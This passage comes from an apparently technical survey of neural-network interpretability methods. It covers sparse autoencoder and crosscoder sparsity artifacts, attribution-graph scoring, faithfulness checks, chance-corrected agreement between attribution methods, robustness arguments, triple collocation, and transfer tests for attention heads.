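*(0.3 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08*

The check averages this over every pair of the SAE's *h* latents:

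*c = [2 / (h × (h − 1))] × sum over all pairs of |cos(a, b)|*

The absolute value is there because latents can mix in negative as well as positive amounts of a feature. The researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest *c*.

In the model with 50 features, *c* was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed roughly in place when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most common features. So the best L0 depends on the size of the SAE as well as the network.

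Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The value of *c* was high at low L0, fell steeply until an L0 of about 200, and then stayed nearly flat, reaching its lowest point there. The SAEs near the bend also did best at sparse probing. On a layer of Llama-3.2-1B, *c* had a clearer minimum, and probing was again best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

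The agreement with probing is encouraging but indirect, because probing depends only on when latents are active, while *c* depends only on their directions. Good probing therefore can't confirm that the directions are right. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so even a frozen random dictionary would get a very low *c*. This makes a low value weak evidence for an SAE, while a high value at low L0 is better evidence against one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise recommend *c* more for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one.

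The tests covered only a few layers, and a single L0 may not suit all the latents in even one layer. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which may mean that L0 was too low for some and too high for others.

### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A sparsity penalty can also create an apparent difference between two networks. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both at once, for instance on a base model and a version of it trained further for chat. Each latent has one activation strength, which the networks share, and two directions, one for each network. Researchers compare the lengths of the directions:

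*score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger length]*

A latent whose base and chat directions have equal length scores 0.5. A latent whose base direction has length 0 scores 1 and seems to exist only in the chat model. The score is therefore an attractive way to find what chat training added.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which the usual penalty can produce a length of 0 for a feature that the base model has. The penalty is proportional to

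*strength × (base length + chat length)*

The first problem is shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and that its activation strength is 1. For each model, training minimises

*(true length − learned length)² + λ × learned length*

The best learned length is the true length minus *λ*/2, or 0 if that is negative. When *λ* is 0.6, the chat length becomes 0.7 and the base length becomes 0. The score rises from 0.85 to 1, although the base model has the feature at nearly a third of its strength in the chat model.

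The second problem arises because the sparsity penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. The penalty is *strength × chat length* for a chat-only latent and *strength × base length* for a base-only copy that is active on the same texts. These add up to exactly the penalty for a shared latent, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

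They expose both problems with a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiplier *β* that best fits its chat direction to the base model's activations:

*β(base) = the β that minimises the sum over texts of ‖β × strength × chat direction − base activation‖²*

They calculate *β*(chat) in the same way from the chat model's activations. A ratio *β*(base)/*β*(chat) near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. To find the cause, they repeat the fit separately on two parts of the base model's activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. If the latent fits the error, its base direction has shrunk to near zero. If it fits the reconstruction, other latents already represent the feature in the base model.

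On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents. Most failed the test used by Minder and colleagues, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the chat-only latents' reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of latents known to be shared. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalise lengths, found fewer chat-only latents, and most of them passed.

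An experiment on the models supports this. The researchers added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. With BatchTopK, adding the highest-scoring half of the latents closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, the highest-scoring half did no better than the other half. When those latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

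A table of sparsity and error would not have shown any of this, because both crosscoders had an L0 of 100 and both closed 78% of the gap when using all of their latents.

### Scoring an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a transcoder contains an error node for each layer and token, which stands for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these nodes. To calculate them, a researcher takes the absolute weights of the edges into each node and divides them by their sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path and adding up all paths gives each node's influence on the output. Every path starts either at an input token or at an error, so

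*influence of tokens + influence of errors = 1*

The first term is the replacement score. Splitting the second term by layer gives the fourth row of the table at the start of this section. The completeness score is more local. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output receives 90% of its input from latents, those latents receive 90% from earlier latents, and these in turn receive 90% from the tokens. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73, because a path has to avoid the errors at every step. With five steps it would be 0.59. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts:

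| Transcoder | L0, all layers | Dead latents | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 41.2% | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 3.0% | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, divided by training | 360 | 3.2% | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU had the worst fit and by far the most dead latents, yet its replacement score was higher than the TopK version's with equal numbers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its higher L0, which gives influence more paths that avoid the errors. In the extreme case, a graph that includes every neuron of the original MLPs has a replacement score of 1, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, but it simplifies nothing. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only at the same L0.

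Even at the same L0, the scores measure how little of the graph is error, not whether the latents compute what the network computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small network that computes a logical formula in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder turned the steps into a sum of direct, one-step connections. If a network first works out *B* from *A* and then *C* from *B*, such a graph can have edges from *A* to *B* and from *A* to *C* but none from *B* to *C*. A sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts because once an early latent is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. A researcher who finds a cluster of early edges should check whether the edges appear in the same place with transcoders trained on single layers before concluding that the network does most of its computation early.

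Direction lengths can also mislead about which layers a latent depends on. *fmxcoders* examined crosscoders trained on several layers of one network. The lengths of a latent's directions were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determined when the latent was active.

### Latents near the cut-off

An attribution graph also has to predict the effects of changing a latent, and small changes can have large effects. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring latents (*k* = 2), and the top three score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.02, the third latent replaces the second, so the second's activation falls from 0.50 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.49. A standard graph predicts only the drop of 0.02, because it assumes that the same latents stay active.

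Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens. Using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, Li set one latent to zero and recomputed the SAE at the next layer. The set of active latents changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

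Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then selects the top *k* again. Li measures error relative to the size of the true change, so an exact prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. In the example above, the standard graph scores 0.98. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the correction reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the median error was only 0.075 even before the correction, because a ReLU latent's strength falls gradually to zero.

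Better predictions of the latents made worse predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted latents into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb in subject-verb agreement, over 4,893 interventions:

| Prediction | Average error in the verb preference |
| --- | --- |
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

This happens because the SAE's description of the activation changes more than the activation does. In the TopK pairs, the latents that entered or left typically added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation. Normally the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the error at its old value, so the excess reached the output. Even a perfect prediction of the latents would probably have had this problem, so the result is as much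 a reason for caution about frozen error terms as about the margin graph. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

The same cut-off helps explain why graphs from different seeds disagree, because much of what is lost in translating one graph to another lies in latents just below the second graph's cut-off. For a few dozen interventions, a researcher can rerun the model instead of using the approximation. Rerunning it for 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

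### A good fit through a different mechanism

A transcoder can have a low L0 and a low error and still compute its output differently from the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple example in which the right mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which requires two latents for each number:

*|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)*

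ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Transcoders trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these latents.

Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same list, *p* = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The network processes this list like any other, but the transcoder learned a new latent that was active on *p* and produced the whole list. Using this one latent instead of the three in the correct mechanism lowers the average L0 by about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 without increasing the error. Both columns of the layer table would look as good as before or better.

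The difference appears when the input changes slightly. One latent that would memorise *p* is

*ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) × p*

For the input [1, 1, 1], the transcoder feature gives the right answer. For [0.9, 1, 1], its strength is 0.9, so by itself it returns [0.9, 0.9, 0.9], while the network returns [0.9, 1, 1]. Changing the first number affects only the first output in the network but all three in the transcoder.

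The table of these effects, with one entry for each input and output, is called the Jacobian. For the first three numbers near *p*, the two Jacobians are

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1, network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, memorising latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

and so on for the other two inputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians to the training, and the memorising latent disappeared, though some of the other latents were still slightly off. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. Olah presents these results as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them.

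The comparison has since produced some worrying results on real language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in each layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's match came from latents that were near copies of single neurons, and the remaining latents matched poorly. The transcoder did better on the usual error figure, leaving much less variance unexplained. But when the researchers put each replacement into the model, the selected neurons, with a trained linear correction, changed the model's predictions less than the transcoder did.

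A poor match doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. Olah expects networks that represent many features with few neurons to have a blurred Jacobian, which a good description shouldn't copy exactly. Transcoders can also recover a mechanism well under favourable conditions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a network whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine with the true vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder's vectors than for the SAE's. But transcoders are designed on the assumption that the output is such a sum, and nobody knows whether this holds in an ordinary language model.

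## Comparing different methods on the same question

A second method with different assumptions may avoid a mistake that the first method makes on every run. For "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher could score each word by gradients, then replace one word at a time and measure how far the model's preference for "are" falls. If both methods rank "keys" highest, the result is probably not a peculiarity of gradients.

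1. Make both methods answer one question. They need the same network, prompts, output (say, the score of "are" minus the score of "is") and reference input. Comparing with "The key to the cabinet" isolates grammatical number, while comparing with blank text does not.
2. Put the results in comparable units. Gradients give a number for every dimension of a word's vector, so the researcher adds them up to get one score per word. If one circuit consists of attention heads and another of latents, it may only be possible to compare which layers they use.
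3. Choose a measure of agreement, and calculate what chance alone would produce.
4. List what the methods share, such as gradients, prompts, a baseline input or a dictionary of latents.

Two methods that look very different can still share a source of error. In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between methods as one sign of a good explanation for time-series classifiers. One of their methods, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over small steps from a baseline input to the real one. Another, RISE, hides random parts of the input and records the network's output. Both use the same "unknown" token to stand for missing information, so if the network responds oddly to that token, both can produce the same wrong explanation.

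### Agreement by chance

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Nearly all of the data scientists thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to models including a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For most of the measures, the researchers looked at the top five features.

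The last column below gives the average score for two random rankings of *d* = 7 features with *k* = 5, when positive and negative signs are equally likely.

| Measure | Definition | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that both methods have in their top *k* | *k*/*d* = 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the feature must also have the same position | 1/*d* = 0.14 |
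| Sign agreement | The same as feature agreement, but the signs must match | *k*/2*d* = 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Both position and sign must match | 1/2*d* = 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues report that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures on COMPAS. These are also the two with the highest chance levels, so the pattern tells us little about the methods. A simple correction puts the measures on a common scale:

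*corrected agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)*

The chance-corrected score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On news articles, with *k* set to a quarter of the average number of words, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input had a feature agreement of 0.61. Chance would give about 0.25, so the corrected score is 0.48.

Beating chance is probably too easy a test, because random circuits overlap so little, as in the earlier example from GPT-2 small. If two methods each return 200 connections and tend to pick them from the same 2,000, perhaps because those carry the largest activations, the circuits will share about 20 connections even if neither method has found anything about the task.

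A better baseline preserves each method's biases by comparing method A's result on one prompt with method B's result on an unrelated prompt. If both methods always favour the second word, they will agree as much on mismatched prompts as on matched ones. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) makes this a formal requirement: methods should agree when they analyse the same input or model, and should not agree when they analyse clearly different ones. Two methods that only trace the edges in an image can pass this test, because they will agree on the same image and not on different ones, but they will also agree when the network's weights are random.

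### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The frequently repeated figure of 84% comes from those 21 and describes a small group of people who already used these tools.

They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On text, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide parts of the input and fit a simple model to the results. On images, they had a rank correlation of 0.90 when compared over patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

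In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The models were small by current standards, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. But one of its patterns is still instructive. On the tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. This is what one would expect from the formulas. Take a model whose output is

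*2a + b*

and an input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. The gradient is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it also gives 2 and 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 and 4, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The first pair ranks *a* first and the second pair ranks *b* first.

None of the four is wrong here. The gradient is the effect of a small change in a feature, while the product is the feature's contribution compared with a value of zero. The agreement within each pair is equally uninformative, since the formulas guarantee it on a linear model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists further cases. For example, DeepLIFT, a popular method, converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs become small. Agreement between two such methods is therefore not independent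 evidence that either is right.

### When disagreement is harmless

When two methods disagree, we can conclude that one of them is wrong only if both answer the same question. Sarpong and Commey trace most differences between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which changes count as local, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through the network.

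The first choice causes problems even in very simple models. Suppose a model's output is a person's income, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the model ignores the wealth of the person's neighbourhood. Income and neighbourhood wealth have a correlation of 0.8, and this person is one standard deviation above average on both. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

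If "unknown" means replacing a feature with a random value from the population, income gets 1 and neighbourhood gets 0. If it means predicting the output from the known features, neighbourhood gets 0.8 when it comes first, because it predicts income, and 0 when it comes second, so it averages 0.4 and income gets the remaining 0.6. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between methods to how they treat unknown features and how they count interactions between features, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

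Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. It becomes well-posed once someone specifies what they want to know. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reads the neighbourhood should accept the attribution of 0 and reject the 0.4. Someone who wants to know what the neighbourhood reveals about the output should accept the 0.4 instead.

Two methods that look inside a network can also disagree without either being wrong. A probe may detect grammatical number at every token after "keys", while activation patching shows that only two of those tokens affect the verb. Both results can be right because the probe tests whether the information is present, and patching tests whether the network uses it. The disagreement would be more serious if two patching methods that used the same replacement and measured the same output located the effect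 in different places. The low overlap among circuit estimators is partly this kind of disagreement.

A difference between networks can also look like a disagreement between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations of different models that made the same prediction, over 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. The paper concludes that neither explanation is wrong, since the models work differently. The percentage is also less severe than it seems, because two random sets of three features out of ten would differ 99% of the time.

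Noise sets another limit. Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other much better than each agrees with itself. If reruns of method A have a correlation of *r*(A) with one another, reruns of method B have a correlation of *r*(B), and the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, then

*highest expected correlation between A and B = √(r(A) × r(B))*

If two methods have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between their results is the square root of the product, about 0.63. A correlation of 0.6 would then be nearly perfect agreement. Most of the gap between 0.6 and 1 would come from noise, which more data would reduce.

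A researcher can check whether a disagreement is harmless by removing the differences between the methods one at a time. If the methods agree once they use the same baseline, the difference in baselines caused the disagreement, and the researcher has to decide which baseline fits the question. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, points out that settings like this can produce disagreement even within a single method. If two methods still disagree by more than noise would explain after the researcher has matched every choice, at least one of them is wrong.

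### Stability under two methods

The choice of method can also affect which network appears to have the more stable explanations. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays. They made heatmaps of the important regions before and after the last phase of training and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

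| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable heatmaps when they are made with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when they are made with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method or testing several. They anticipate the objection that the two methods measure different things, and seem right to answer that this is even more reason not to generalise from one.

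ResNet50V2 comes last both times, so the result is not the complete reversal they call it. The last two columns, which come from their own results, suggest that the measure matters more than the method. When stability is measured by the correlation between the old and new heatmaps instead of the overlap, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods.

The overlap isn't corrected for chance, which may be part of the reason. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80% of the image have a Jaccard index of about 0.67, so a network with large, vague heatmaps could look very stable. Both methods also rely on gradients, so the experiment doesn't show what a gradient-free method would produce.

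### The argument from independent methods

The usual reason for trusting agreement between methods comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result might come from the simplifications rather than the biology. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that follows from all the models a "robust theorem".

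Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended this to measurements and experiments. We trust that a table is real because sight and touch find its edges in the same place, and few illusions would fool both. If each of *m* independent ways of reaching a result fails with probability *p*, they all fail with probability

*pᵐ*

so three ways that each fail 10% of the time all fail only once in a thousand. Wimsatt recommends four steps: use a variety of independent processes, look for what stays the same, find the conditions under which it stays the same, and explain the cases where it doesn't. He warns that people often assume independence on weak evidence, which makes a result look robust when it is not.

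Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to the argument from agreement among models. If we know that one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But their agreement proves nothing if they are all false, as Levins said his were, or if we don't know whether any of them is true.

In his reply, Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, separated each model into a common core *C* and a variable part *V*. Suppose that

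*C and V₁ imply R, C and V₂ imply R, and so on*

If the variable parts cover every possibility, then *C* alone implies *R*. If they cover only a wide range, it is at least more plausible that *R* depends on *C* and not on the simplifications. This answers the logical objection well, but it shows only what follows from *C*. Levins says that confidence in *C* itself has to come from observation.

In analyses of neural networks, the assumption that different methods share is often the part in doubt. If two circuit methods both estimate effects from gradients and differ only in how they average them, their agreement shows that the choice of averaging doesn't matter, not that gradients estimate the effects well. Levins's paper has an example of agreement that came from a shared assumption. Two quite different population models implied that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population.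 Both contained the unintended assumption that a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, and adding outside predation to the simpler model could reverse the result.

Different experimental methods can also agree on a wrong result. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, under both electron and light microscopes and with several ways of preparing the samples. Most scientists now think it was an artefact, partly because of newer preparation methods. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use this case to distinguish two kinds of independence. Methods that differ in their materials and theories may still not be probabilistically independent, and their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if they are. A shared assumption does no harm if it is practically certain, as with the optics of a microscope.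 The assumptions to look for in step 4 of the procedure are therefore those that are both shared and doubtful.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define the right kind of diversity. Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that probabilistic independence doesn't capture it. On his account, a new method adds diversity by ruling out rival explanations. This account is the most practical one for interpretability. A researcher who suspects that a result is an artifact of using gradients should choose a second method that doesn't use them, even if it uses the same prompts.

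Schuster and Boge apply the argument to explanations of AI models. They first require each method to be stable by itself, meaning that it should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Agreement between methods counts only if each method is stable and the methods have the same goal. They treat both stability and agreement as necessary for trust, and acknowledge that several methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Their paper contains no experiments and leaves open how strongly passing these tests correlates with being correct.

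### Triple collocation

Triple collocation, a technique from remote sensing, shows what a shared error does. Suppose a satellite, a radar and a ground sensor all measure soil moisture at many places, and nobody knows the true values. Triple collocation uses the three sets of measurements to estimate how large each instrument's errors are. With only two instruments, a researcher can't tell which one's error caused a disagreement.

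Each reading is the truth plus an error, *xᵢ = t + eᵢ*. The errors average zero. When we subtract one reading from another, the truth cancels:

*x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂*

Let *D₁₂* be the variance of this difference, and let *v₁*, *v₂* and *v₃* be the error variances. If the errors are unrelated to one another, then

*D₁₂ = v₁ + v₂*
*D₁₃ = v₁ + v₃*
*D₂₃ = v₂ + v₃*

There are three equations and three unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves 2*v₁*, so

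*v₁ = ½ (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)*

and similarly for the others. If every true error variance is 1, each *D* is 2, and the formula correctly returns 1 for each instrument.

Now suppose the first two instruments share part of their error, with a covariance of 0.6. The true error variances are still 1. The shared part cancels when we subtract one from the other, so

*D₁₂ = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8*

while *D₁₃* and *D₂₃* are still 2. The estimates become

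| Instrument | True error variance | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | ½ (0.8 + 2 − 2) = 0.4 |
| Second | 1 | ½ (0.8 + 2 − 2) = 0.4 |
| Third | 1 | ½ (2 + 2 − 0.8) = 1.6 |

All three instruments are equally accurate, but the two with correlated errors appear four times as accurate as the third. The disagreements don't reveal this problem, because three instruments that had independent errors with variances of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 would disagree in exactly the same way.

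Using these estimates to combine the readings gives a less accurate result than a plain average. A researcher who weights each instrument by the inverse of its estimated variance gives the first two 44% each and the third 11%. The calculated error variance of the combined reading is then 0.18, but the actual variance is 0.64. A plain average of the three would have had an error variance of 0.47.

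In general, the estimate for the first instrument is

*v₁ − cov(e₁, e₂) − cov(e₁, e₃) + cov(e₂, e₃)*

This variance estimate is sometimes negative. A variance can't be negative, so either an assumption has failed or the sample is too small. The assumptions can also fail when the estimate is positive.

The calculation can also be applied to attribution methods that score the same words on many prompts, provided the scores are on a common scale and there is one true score for the methods to measure. A researcher who used it on plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients would probably conclude that the first two are accurate and the third is poor, only because the first two are nearly the same method. A majority vote among methods has the same defect, and so do econometric tests that compare several instruments with a common flaw.

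If all three errors have a covariance of 0.6 with one another, every estimate falls to 0.4. The shared error is then indistinguishable from the truth, and adding a fourth method with the same error would not help. A fourth method without that error would help, but it would appear to be the worst of the four. A researcher should therefore find out why a method disagrees with the others before discarding it.

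## Moving an intervention to a new prompt, input distribution or model

Suppose a researcher disables an attention head and the model no longer predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Restoring the head's original activation at every token brings "are" back. This doesn't show that the head carries the information "the subject is plural", because restoring every activation would undo the damage whatever the head carried. Restoring the activation at only some tokens shows where the model depends on the head, but not what the head contributes.

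A harder test is to move the activation into another prompt. If the head carries "plural", its activation from "The keys to the cabinet" should make the model prefer "are" after "The report on the table". There is no reason to expect this effect if the activation carries something about keys, or only keeps the model working normally on the first prompt.

1. Match the source prompt, which supplies the activation, to the target prompt, which receives it. They should have the same template and possible answers but ask for different computations.
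2. Run a same-computation control, with a source that asks for the same computation as the target. If the output moves just as much, the effect isn't specific to the computation.
3. Run a same-answer control, with a source that has the target's answer but asks for a different computation. Similar movement here suggests that the activation carries an answer or general context.
4. Add a random change of the same size, in case any large disturbance would do.
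5. Run a positive control, which is the same procedure on a case where a transferable state is known to exist.
6. Require the model's top answer to change to the one that the source's computation would give, and to do so more often than in the controls.

### Four tests of an attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this procedure to attention heads in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke arranges the evidence as a ladder of four tests:

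| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Sets the head's output to zero | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Trains a probe on the head's activations | The information is present there |
| Same-prompt repair | Restores the original activation at some tokens | The model needs the head at those tokens |
| Transfer | Moves the activation to a prompt that asks for something else | The head carries a reusable computation |

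To find candidates, Quirke disabled each head and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. The best candidates had the highest

*selectivity = damage to one task − largest damage to any other task*

In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the five best attention heads for clock times lowered the log-probability by 1.875 on questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. The head therefore seemed a good candidate for carrying "add" or "subtract" from the question to the answer.

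Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition question to a matched subtraction question. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But in the same-computation control it rose by 1.338, or about 3.8 times as likely. The log-probabilities of other answers rose too, including impossible ones. The activation had carried over general context from the source prompt, not the operation. These figures have no confidence intervals, so the control's effect may not actually be larger, but a head that carried the operation should have had a clearly larger effect than the control.

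Other heads failed the transfer test more clearly. Restoring one head in Llama repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Restoring a head for comparisons repaired 95% of the damage, but transferring its activation moved the answer slightly in the wrong direction. Eight of the representative heads and groups of heads that Quirke reports passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, but none of the eight transferred cleanly.

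The requirement that the answer change also mattered. In another Qwen head, Quirke found a direction related to choosing the largest or smallest item. Adding it raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, and stronger doses had larger effects. But on ten prompts where the candidate answers were close, the same dose didn't change any of the answers.

### What a failed transfer shows

A failed transfer is evidence against the claim that this activation, at these tokens, carries the computation. The model could still keep it somewhere else, spread it over several components, or rebuild it later from the rest of the prompt. The procedure could also be too weak to move a state that does exist, so the positive control is needed to check for this.

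Quirke's positive controls only partly rule out this last possibility. The first used a function vector, an average of attention-head outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The failed transfers were all instances of this harder case, because each target prompt already specified a different computation.

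For the second control, Quirke trained a small transformer to add and subtract single digits, ignoring any tens digit. One of three training runs stored the choice of operation in a compact form. In that run, the intervention overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. This shows that the method can override an instruction, but the evidence comes from one toy network and a state in the residual stream. Neither control shows that the method would detect a state carried by attention heads in a large model.

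Repeated failures can at least limit how large an effect is. Quirke also tried to switch the inner operation in Qwen's answers to problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. None of 32 attempts in either direction produced the other operation's answer. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate *p* that would produce 32 failures in a row with a probability of 2.5%:

*(1 − p)³² = 0.025, so p = 0.109*

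This excludes the 30% success rate that Quirke chose in advance as a reference. In one of the two directions, however, the intervention hardly disturbed the model, so the zero there is weaker evidence. The full transfer tests also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Without a positive control, a transfer test is much better at supporting a claim than at refuting it. In an invented example, 60% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones pass the test. A pass raises belief in a claim from 50% to 92%, but a failure lowers it only to 30%. If a convincing positive control showed that 95% of right claims would pass, a failure would lower belief from 50% to 5%.

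### Circuits for common and rare words

Researchers can also find a circuit on one kind of input and test it on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this with a copying task. The input is five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth word next. The rule is the same for common and rare words. The researchers drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixed set. They searched for a circuit on each sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

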